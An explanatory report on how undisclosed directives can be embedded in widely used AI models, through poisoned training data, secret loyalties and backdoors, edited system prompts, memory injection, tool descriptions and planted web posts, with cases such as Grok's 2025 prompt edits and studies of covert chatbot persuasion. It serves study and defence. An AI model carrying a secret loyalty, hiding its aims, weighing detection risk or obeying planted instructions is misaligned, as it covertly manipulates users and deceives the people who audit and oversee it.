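# Hidden directives in widely used AI models: how they could be embedded and why they are hard to find

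## What is an undisclosed directive in an AI model?

An undisclosed directive is something a person or organisation builds into an AI model, or into the text and software around it, to steer the model towards a particular end without telling the people affected. A mild example is a secret instruction to recommend a sponsor's hotels. A serious one is training that makes a model advance a foreign government's interests while it otherwise works as a normal assistant. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which are used in chatbots and coding assistants. Many companies can build products on the same model, so a directive inside it can affect all of those products.

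### From training data to finished product

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, are numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training for policymakers. These stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

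The developer first collects and filters an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet trained for a particular role. The developer chooses the pretraining data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that this choice greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. Anyone outside the company can also try to influence the model by publishing text where a developer may collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, call this a "spray and pray" operation. The outsider needs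 no access to the company, but cannot control whether the planted text gets through the filters or influences the model as intended.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Most of the data at this stage is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering here to need an insider, except where a company trains on feedback from ordinary users. An insider may also be able to replace the file of weights with a doctored one. If the developer releases the weights for download, anyone can fine-tune a copy and distribute it.

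Users reach a model through a product. The company that builds the product, called the operator, usually writes a system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. A conversation can have more than one system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the model's developer sets a foundation prompt, the operator adds its own, and the user's message ranks last, so either prompt can override it. For example, the developer's prompt might make the model a helpful assistant, and the operator's might have it give healthy recipes.

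Many products now run the model as an agent, which reads documents, remembers earlier sessions and uses tools such as email or a command line. Software called a harness assembles the text that the model receives, runs its tool calls, supplies credentials and applies approval rules. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the harness largely determines how much harm a hidden behaviour can do. A behaviour that might only produce suspicious text in a chat window could delete files if the harness gives the model access to them. Operators configure the harness, plug-in authors extend it, and anybody who can email the agent or edit a page it reads can put text in front of the model. Outsiders therefore have the most influence over raw training data and over what an agent reads in daily use, while the developer and the operator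 control most of the stages in between.

### Three tests

An influence on a model counts as a hidden directive only if it meets three tests. It must change how the model behaves, it must serve an end that some person or organisation chose, and at least some of the affected parties, whether users, operators or auditors, must not know about it. Four invented cases show how these tests work.

Suppose a developer publishes a document which states that its model will not help write malware and will stay neutral about elections. This is an open directive because anyone can read it, even though it steers the model and serves the developer's ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents of this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It also describes a commitment never to use system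 messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment does not bind other companies that write their own prompts for OpenAI's models. In *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for Anthropic's Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith state that the company may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, "without broad publication", though always within the constitution's limits. A developer with an open policy can therefore still have unpublished guidelines, and outsiders have to trust that these stay within the policy's limits.

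A bank might use a private system prompt to keep its assistant's answers short and formal. Strictly, this prompt meets all three tests, although few customers would act differently if they read it. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) reports that providers generally keep system prompts private and that most platforms instruct the model to conceal them. The definition has to cover harmless secrets as well as harmful ones because customers cannot tell which kind a prompt is without reading it.

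A travel assistant with a hidden instruction to favour one hotel chain, which pays for the privilege, passes the tests as well, and here the secrecy matters. The customer assumes that the ranking reflects price and quality and would discount it on learning of the payment. The hotel chain is the principal, the party whose interests the directive serves. (The word has another meaning in Anthropic's document, where Askell and Carlsmith use it for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as operators and users. The principal of a hidden directive may never appear in the conversation at all.)

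Finally, a recruiter's model might mark down applicants from rural schools because it learned to do so from past hiring records. The applicants don't know about this pattern, and it steers the model's behaviour, but it is a bias and not a directive because nobody chose it as an end. It harms the applicants just as much. If the recruiter later notices the pattern and keeps quiet because a client likes it, somebody has now chosen that end, and the bias has become a directive even though the model hasn't changed.

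Unplanned biases can also be well hidden. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines cases where a model's own values shape its answers without being disclosed. In one of its tests, Anthropic's published system prompt for claude.ai cut the share of biased runs by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but did not make the models' written reasoning any more open about the remaining bias.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

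Much of the research on planted behaviour concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, which can be a particular input or circumstance. Some backdoors are protective. For example, a model's owner can plant a secret response that later shows where a copied model came from. Li and Kim (2026), in *Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, propose the neutral name "secret alignment" for all such covert links between trigger and behaviour. They would treat the protective ones as insecure by default, until rigorous evaluation supports the claim that they are secure.

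Planting a secret loyalty is more ambitious. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be an adversary state or an executive at an AI company. The definition excludes loyalties that a developer documents openly, however strong they are. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to deal with those. Their summary of the work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. That condition would exclude, for instance, Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views on some political questions, if its developer xAI is right that the tendency was unintended.

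Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty acts. At the narrow end it waits for one password or signal; at the broad end the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action space breadth is the model's freedom in what it then does, from one pre-specified act, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, to whatever it judges most useful. Both are matters of degree, and the extremes look like this:

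| | Attacker fixes the action | Model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Fixed-trigger backdoor: a set phrase produces a set flaw in code | Password-triggered loyalty: after the password, the model looks for ways to help its principal |
| **Broad activation** | Constant slant: the same favourable line whenever the subject comes up | Always-active loyalty: the model looks for openings in every task and selects its own means |

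An attacker who plants a fixed-trigger backdoor decides in advance both when the model acts and what it does, whereas one who plants an always-active loyalty supplies only a goal. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), the model itself must then represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and pick a suitable action.

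Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's capability. They argue that the method of attack may be identical in both cases, and that poisoned data that creates a simple bias in today's models could produce scheming in a more capable one. If they are right, the same attack will become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if attackers learn nothing new. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for a sophisticated loyalty, but expected that to change soon.

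*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses a single scale instead of two, running from backdoors through narrow loyalties to broad ones. This is simpler, but it leaves no clear place for the password-triggered loyalty, which acts only under narrow conditions and then does a wide range of things. That gap matters because *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts loyalties at the broad end of either dimension among the most worrying.

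### A directive as a conditional policy

Matsuoka writes hidden behaviour as a conditional policy: one pattern of behaviour when the trigger condition holds, another when it does not. He labels the two patterns "malicious" and "benign". With more neutral labels, the formula is

$$
p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{directed}}(a \mid x, e, m, h) & \text{if } T(x, e, m, h) = 1 \\
p_{\text{ordinary}}(a \mid x, e, m, h) & \text{if } T(x, e, m, h) = 0
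\end{cases}
$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the system produces output or action $a$, given everything that affects it. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x$ is the current conversation. The environment, $e$, includes retrieved documents and tool descriptions. The variable $m$ is stored memory and configuration, and $h$ is the state of the harness and its rules, including any system prompt. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise.

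Suppose the travel assistant normally recommends the sponsor's hotels in 20% of its answers. The directive raises this to 60%, but only for business travellers, who send 2% of the questions. Over all questions, the sponsor's share is 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 60%, or 20.8%. A tester who looks at the average will see a rise of only 0.8 percentage points, and one who poses only as a holidaymaker will see no change. Matsuoka's list of triggers includes dates, languages, combinations of ordinary topics, the presence of a particular tool, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation, so a trigger need not be an odd string of characters.

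The formula also helps show where a directive can be. Training can write the rule into the weights, $\theta$. The rule can also be in the text supplied to a model with clean weights, for example in a system prompt or a memory record with an instruction about business travellers. Or the software can apply the rule by checking who is asking and reordering the search results before they reach the model. The customer might get the same recommendation in each case, but the way to remove the directive depends on where it is. Installing a clean copy of the weights removes a rule in $\theta$ but not one in memory, and clearing the memory removes only a rule stored there.

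The formula fits some directives better than others. Lamerton and Roger, who trained Qwen models to favour a politician, define a narrow loyalty in nearly the same terms, as a rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal only when the activation condition is met. The formula fits an always-active loyalty less well. Joe Kwon observes that the "trigger" in that case is the model's own assessment that conditions are favourable, so an auditor has no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

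### Planted and accidental goals

Models can also acquire goals that nobody intended, because training rewards outputs and different internal goals can produce the same outputs. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* classifies the goals of "schemers", the field's word for models that hide their real aims, by where a goal came from and what it aims at. A goal can be planted or accidental, and either kind can be a loyalty or something else. An employee might tamper with fine-tuning data to make a model loyal to that employee, while an extremist might poison pretraining data to insert an ideology. A badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to the company's chief executive, and reinforcement learning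 could accidentally give another a drive for self-preservation. According to the essay, most real cases will probably be planted loyalties or accidental goals of other kinds.

Whether a directive was planted or arose by accident in training matters because a planted directive has a person behind it. That person has to interfere with training through systems that the developer can restrict and log, and may leave traces there. They can also be deterred by the threat of losing their career and perhaps their freedom. But someone who knows which audits the developer uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes, while nobody does this for an accidental directive. The attacker also faces a risk, since training may not produce the goal they wanted. They could hand power to a model they believe is loyal and find that it has a different hidden goal, which would harm both them and the developer.

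*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that models from different companies are unlikely to have the same planted loyalty, because one attacker would have to infiltrate each company, whereas accidental misalignment may have the same causes everywhere. I expect this is more true of tampering by insiders than of poisoned public text, which several developers could collect and use to train their models.

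An accidental loyalty is not a directive by the three tests, because nobody chose it, but it benefits the chief executive in the same way. The same essay on schemer motivations warns that if such accidents turn out to be common, they will make deliberate loyalties easier to deny, because a model's loyalty to a particular employee would no longer incriminate that employee. This excuse would be most plausible for people who already feature prominently in the training data.

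## What changes when many services run on the same model?

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how one person can hide a flaw in a compiler, a tool that many other programs depend on to translate the source code programmers write into the binary code a computer runs. The flaw could reach everyone who used the compiler, even people who had checked every line of their own code. Companies that build on a shared AI model are in much the same position.

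### Thompson's compiler

Unix programmers wrote their C compiler in C, so they needed the old compiler's binary to produce each new version. Thompson began with a harmless example, adding a new symbol to the language. A programmer puts the symbol's numerical code into the compiler's source, compiles it once and installs the result. The number can then be removed from the source, because the installed binary supplies it to every later version. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

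His attack uses the same property:

1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, it now produces a version that also accepts a password of his choosing.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot that rule, so he adds another one. When the compiler processes its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
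4. He deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed binary will put both rules into any new compiler it compiles, and that new compiler will insert the extra password into the login program. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

According to thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he ran the attack internally. Somebody in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in Thompson's code. They rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which unintentionally removed the backdoor.

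The analogy with AI is strongest on the location of the flaw. A company that builds on a shared model can read its own prompts and code and find nothing wrong, because the directive is in the model itself. Coding models are an even closer match, since they write other software. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service that used to break into codebases one at a time and now only has to subvert one of the few coding agents that write most of a country's new code.

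The analogy is weaker for inheritance. Thompson wrote explicit rules, so he could be sure that each new compiler would contain them. Training gives an attacker no such certainty, and a directive may weaken when another company trains the model further. (A directive may also be able to pass between models through training data that looks harmless, which a later section covers.)

Hidden directives are harder to check for in AI models than in compilers. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure for compilers. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the new binary with the suspect one. A difference can expose an inserted rule. AI models have no practical equivalent, because training a large model again would not normally give the same weights. If the directive came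 from poisoned data, the retrained model could also learn it.

### One model or five

Suppose each AI model has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden directive. If all of a country's services run on one model, there is a 1% chance that a directive affects all of them and a 99% chance that none are affected. If the services are instead spread evenly over five models with independent risks, the chance that all five carry a directive is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

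On average, 1% of services are affected either way, but using five models makes it less likely that all of them fail and more likely that some do. This helps a government that needs some working systems to fall back on, but it hurts a ministry that sends the same confidential file to all five models, because a single leak is enough to expose it.

The figure of one in ten billion holds only if the risks are independent. Suppose instead that a common source, such as poisoned public text or a shared ancestor model, has a 0.1% chance of planting a directive in all five models at once. Each model's total risk is still 1%, with the rest coming from separate causes.

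| Arrangement | All services affected | At least some services affected |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Five independent models | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Five models with a common source of risk | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |

The common source accounts for only a tenth of each model's risk, but it makes a failure of all the models ten million times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

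Some evidence suggests that models from different companies are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. The explanations offered in the paper include overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar network designs. But some of this correlation would appear among any forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes everybody wrong in the same direction. For example, forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources of information.

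*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so the best models on the market may be the least independent of each other.

These are ordinary errors, and they don't show that hidden directives would also be correlated. They are relevant mainly to the risk of poisoned public text, because they suggest that different companies' models learn similar things from similar material.

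### Products with an unnamed ancestor

A shared base model is a more direct problem, and customers can't always see it. In March 2026 the company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) cites a Cursor employee as saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi.

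A similar case arose the same month in Japan. At launch, Rakuten (2026) described Rakuten AI 3.0 as a model of about 700 billion parameters, optimised for Japanese and developed by "leveraging the best from the open source community". The technology site Kocpc reported that less than a day later outsiders found the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 named in the published configuration file. A configuration file identifies a model's design but doesn't by itself prove where the weights came from.

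Other people have since made new models from Rakuten's. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* is a compressed copy. *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, by TylorShine, is a merged model made by adding the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 to those of DeepSeek-R1 and subtracting those of DeepSeek V3. The subtraction is meant to isolate what Rakuten added, which makes sense only if Rakuten's model began as DeepSeek V3. A customer who used both Rakuten's model and the merged model might think they had two independent suppliers, when both models probably have the same ancestor.

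None of this is evidence of a directive in Kimi or DeepSeek, and building on an open model is normal practice. But a buyer who doesn't know which model a product was built on can't tell which row of the table applies. Concentration is also hard to measure, because a count of the products on each base model will miss those whose makers don't name the base.

### How many people a rare directive reaches

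A directive that acts very rarely can still affect many people. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and a directive alters one answer a week for one user in 10,000, it affects 120,000 people every week. If the average user asks 20 questions a week, the chatbot gives 24 billion answers, of which one in 200,000 is altered. A tester who draws 10,000 answers at random has about a 5% chance of getting even one altered answer, and would then have to recognise it.

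The effect of altered answers depends on how easily a model can persuade the people who read them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a situation similar to the travel assistant with a paying sponsor. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

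| What the reader used | Readers who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The covert chatbot was much less persuasive than the open one, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did, and only 14.6% of its users said they had noticed any bias. These users did not seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar in place of the book, they kept the book about as often as people in the other groups did. When the researchers told them about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points.

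A model can also shift opinions when nobody has asked for its advice. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write short essays on debatable topics and gave some of them an autocomplete tool set up to favour one side. In the first of two experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the side it favoured than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, and it was larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a list.

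The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand. Their opinions again shifted towards the tool's side. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

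Other research has found that a warning can make people harder for a model to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examines conversations in which a model tried to talk people out of a misconception. In the control group, 34.4% fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had received a strong message about the model's political bias. The warning in this case made people resist a correction, and users of a model with an undisclosed directive get no warning.

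Whoever writes the directive needs little skill at persuasion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an assistant. In the emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a talk with a neutral assistant, compared with 42.3% when the assistant had a hidden objective. Also giving the assistant a set of established psychological tactics made almost no difference (41.5%). The choice of model doesn't seem to matter much either. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports none between six models in how far they moved the beliefs of 4,088 Americans.

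Multiplying these effects by a billion users would be a mistake, because a free e-book is a low-stakes choice and the autocomplete study measured opinions only in the short term. Mor Naaman, one of the study's authors, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. To change that many, the directive in the example above would have to change the votes of one in six of the people it reached in a week, and everyone whose vote changed would have to live in Pennsylvania. A directive that targeted voters there could do it much more easily, which is one reason an attacker might prefer a narrow directive to a general slant.

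### Fleets of agents

When the shared model runs agents, a directive can also delete files or send messages. Matsuoka analyses what would have to happen for many agents to turn destructive together. Six conditions must all hold:

- The agents contain a dormant directive, in their weights, memory or plug-ins.
- The directive survives until someone needs it.
- A trigger activates it.
- The surrounding software gives the agents real authority to act.
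- Something valuable is within reach of that authority.
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The directive must also reach many agents. It can ship with a popular model or plug-in, or an attacker can write it into shared memory later. In both cases, a widely sent message can then trigger it. Compromised agents can also pass the directive to one another, the way a computer worm spreads.

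Defenders who reliably prevent any one of the six conditions stop the harm on every route. For example, backups that the agents cannot touch make recovery possible however the directive arrived. Closing a single route achieves much less, because a company that carefully scans every new model can still miss a directive that somebody writes into shared memory afterwards.

Matsuoka illustrates the worm route with two groups of agents: networked ones, which can write messages and shared files, and more isolated ones, which read some of what the first group produces. He describes the spread with a matrix:

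$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The top row means that one compromised networked agent will, before anyone removes it, compromise on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. The bottom row gives the same two figures for a compromised isolated agent. Within either group alone the infection would die out, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the groups also infect each other, and the overall growth factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, takes this into account:

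$$
\rho(B) = \frac{0.75 + 0.45 + \sqrt{(0.75 - 0.45)^2 + 4 \times 0.40 \times 0.55}}{2} \approx 1.092
$$

So eventually each generation of infections is about 9% larger than the one before. Matsuoka then supposes that the defenders isolate messages, quarantine imported files, lock the agents' startup settings and remove compromised agents faster. The top row falls to 0.35 and 0.08 and the bottom row to 0.10 and 0.12, which lowers the growth factor to 0.381. The infection now shrinks by more than 60% each generation, even though none of the four figures is zero.

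Matsuoka invented all of these numbers, so they can't be used to estimate how fast a real infection would spread. They do show that an organisation can test two groups of agents separately, find both safe, and still have an unsafe system. The calculation also leaves out the most important case for a shared model, in which the directive is already in the weights. Every agent then has it from the day of release, and isolating the agents from each other won't remove it.

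Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident that had followed the whole path, though parts of it have happened separately. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 software packages and carried code to wipe a user's files under certain conditions, but it was conventional malware and did not use a model to spread. Matsuoka warns against adding such cases together, because evidence for each step doesn't show that the steps work in combination. He considers the full scenario technically credible but doesn't predict that it will occur.

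### Scrutiny and repair

Sharing a model can also reduce the risk of a hidden directive, because a widely used model gets more scrutiny than an obscure one and its developer can afford better security and testing. Outsiders noticed which models Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 were built on soon after launch, and a user in another department discovered the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. If the risk were 0.1% for a well-guarded shared model and 1% for each of five poorly guarded ones, services on the shared model would be ten times less likely to have a directive on average. However, all five services would still be far more likely to have one at the same time than if they used independent models.

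A central supplier can also repair a fault for everyone. In July 2025 an attacker used a misconfigured access token to put destructive instructions into an official release of the coding extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. According to Matsuoka, a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Amazon revoked the token, removed the instructions and issued a new version through the same channel that had distributed the compromised one.

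How much having more users helps depends on the kind of fault. The outsiders identified Kimi and DeepSeek from names in plain text, but a directive in the weights has no such label. More users will help to find one only if some of them encounter the trigger and realise that the answer is wrong. Few of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study realised this.

A developer can replace a model that it hosts itself, but Matsuoka points out that derived models, compressed versions and offline copies may stay in use after the original is replaced. Their owners may not know that they need the fix, particularly if nobody told them which base model they had. Until they replace these models, a leaked or reconstructed trigger will work for any attacker who learns it.

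Replacing the model also doesn't fix the work it has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the developer discovers after nine months that the coding agent is compromised. By then the agent has written nearly all of the country's new code. Companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

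## How can a directive be hidden without changing the model itself?

A model's weights don't change while it answers questions, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so any information it needs about a conversation must be sent as text with each request. Anyone who can add to that text can steer the model without changing its weights, and the system prompt is the most powerful place to do so.

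### How one prompt reaches every conversation

When a user sends a message, the service's software builds one long text and passes it to the model. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by descriptions of the available tools, saved facts about the user, the conversation so far and the new message. Markers separate these parts, and post-training teaches the model which of them takes priority. The model then generates a reply to the whole text. The software rebuilds the text, including the system prompt, for each new message.

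All servers normally use a single copy of the system prompt. An employee who edits it changes the start of every later request, so the edit can reach millions of conversations within minutes. Replacing a model takes longer. In April 2025, an update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

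Users see none of this because the chat window shows only their own messages and the replies. Of the eight developers covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published their prompts. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps, but not products that other companies build on Claude, and they leave out the descriptions of some tools.

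### Memory, tools and documents

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, telling it to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different attempts from 31 legitimate businesses, including health and finance firms.

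These were attempts whose success varied between assistants and over time, so nobody knows how many users they affected. Most assistants let users read and delete saved memories, but users have to think to check them, and may not connect a recommendation with a button they clicked weeks earlier.

A tool description is a short text that explains to the model what a tool does and when to use it. Whoever writes the description for a travel plug-in could add an instruction to put a sponsor's hotels first. Every agent with the plug-in would then have the directive, although neither the model's developer nor the operator wrote it. Matsuoka lists several other places where a directive could be hidden, including startup files and the records of past tasks that some agents consult.

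Even more people can hide a directive in the documents a model retrieves. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 3 apparently searched posts on the social network X for every answer. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer that required no access to xAI's systems. Stelzer posted instructions on X together with a made-up word, and when a user's question contained that word, Grok replied with a haiku praising a particular AI product.

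Planted text can also target particular users. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An instruction in a document could therefore change the answers only for users in one country.

### The February 2025 instruction

On 23 February 2025, six days after the release of Grok 3, X users found an instruction in its prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A post by a user called Wyatt Walls, reproduced in Latin Times (2025), shows the instruction in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Finding it took no special skill; according to eWeek, a user asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to print all its instructions.

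The instruction didn't fully work. VentureBeat reports that Walls still got Grok to criticise both men. The weights had not changed, so Grok could still produce what it had learned about them in training.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved.

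xAI removed the instruction on the day users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025). It is unclear when the employee had added it, but users of Grok 3 can't have had it for more than about six days. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because xAI left its prompts open to users. At that point "open" meant that Grok would print its prompt for anyone who asked.

### The May 2025 change

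At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the country's white farmers, when answering questions on other subjects. These included baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025).

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok replied by discussing attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's repeated nearly the same points, and Golbeck concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" the response.

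CNBC Africa reports that journalists got the same behaviour from several accounts. When they asked Grok whether somebody had programmed it to discuss the subject, it first answered that the circumstances suggested a deliberate adjustment, but by Thursday morning it answered that nobody had programmed it to do so. Neither answer is good evidence, because the first drew on users' posts and news coverage of the incident, and the second came a day after somebody had edited the prompt.

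The episode lasted "a few hours" on Wednesday, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

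xAI blamed a "rogue employee", CNN reports, but did not identify the person. It didn't publish the wording of the edit either. Musk has often made similar claims about South Africa, and outsiders have no way to check whether the employee acted alone or whose interests the edit was meant to serve.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that the public could review every edit. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The first prompts were online that Thursday.

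Publishing a system prompt helps only if it is the prompt in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed several lines in its system prompt. Willison found that one of those lines appeared nowhere in the published history. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended updating the public copy automatically. xAI did publish later fixes, including one for Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions.

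By November 2025 the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, two features on X and some text that xAI adds for business customers. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from about a year after the collection opened, lists the latest update as six months old. A reader can't tell whether the prompts hadn't changed in that time or the public copies were out of date.

### Serving something other than what was tested

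Most customers get answers over the internet from whatever the company is running at the time. Someone with access to the servers could also install different weights or a different prompt without changing the product name.

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes how an attacker could fine-tune or prompt a model to be secretly loyal, then replace a widely used model with it. The replacement would never have been audited. Davidson thinks this could be much easier than a sophisticated data-poisoning attack.

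An attacker who poisons training data has to get it past the developer's filters, and the resulting behaviour has to work as intended after training and go undetected in audits. An attacker who plans to swap the model can train the substitute directly and test it in private until it works, and the auditors will be looking at another model. But the swap requires access to the company's live systems.

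Davidson treats substitution purely as a security problem, because better audits can't help if the company isn't running the model it audited. In a rough research note from January 2026, he wrote that he suspected leading AI companies did not yet reliably prevent it, but he cited no case of such an attack. One defence is to compare digital fingerprints of the audited files and the files on the servers, though this fails if the attacker also controls the comparison.

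Some services already switch models openly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes certain sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test of AI agents in which the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable answered itself and 17.6% on diverted tasks. Without the notices, a tester would have seen what looked like a single model with an overall score of 22.0%.

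### Comparison with directives in the weights

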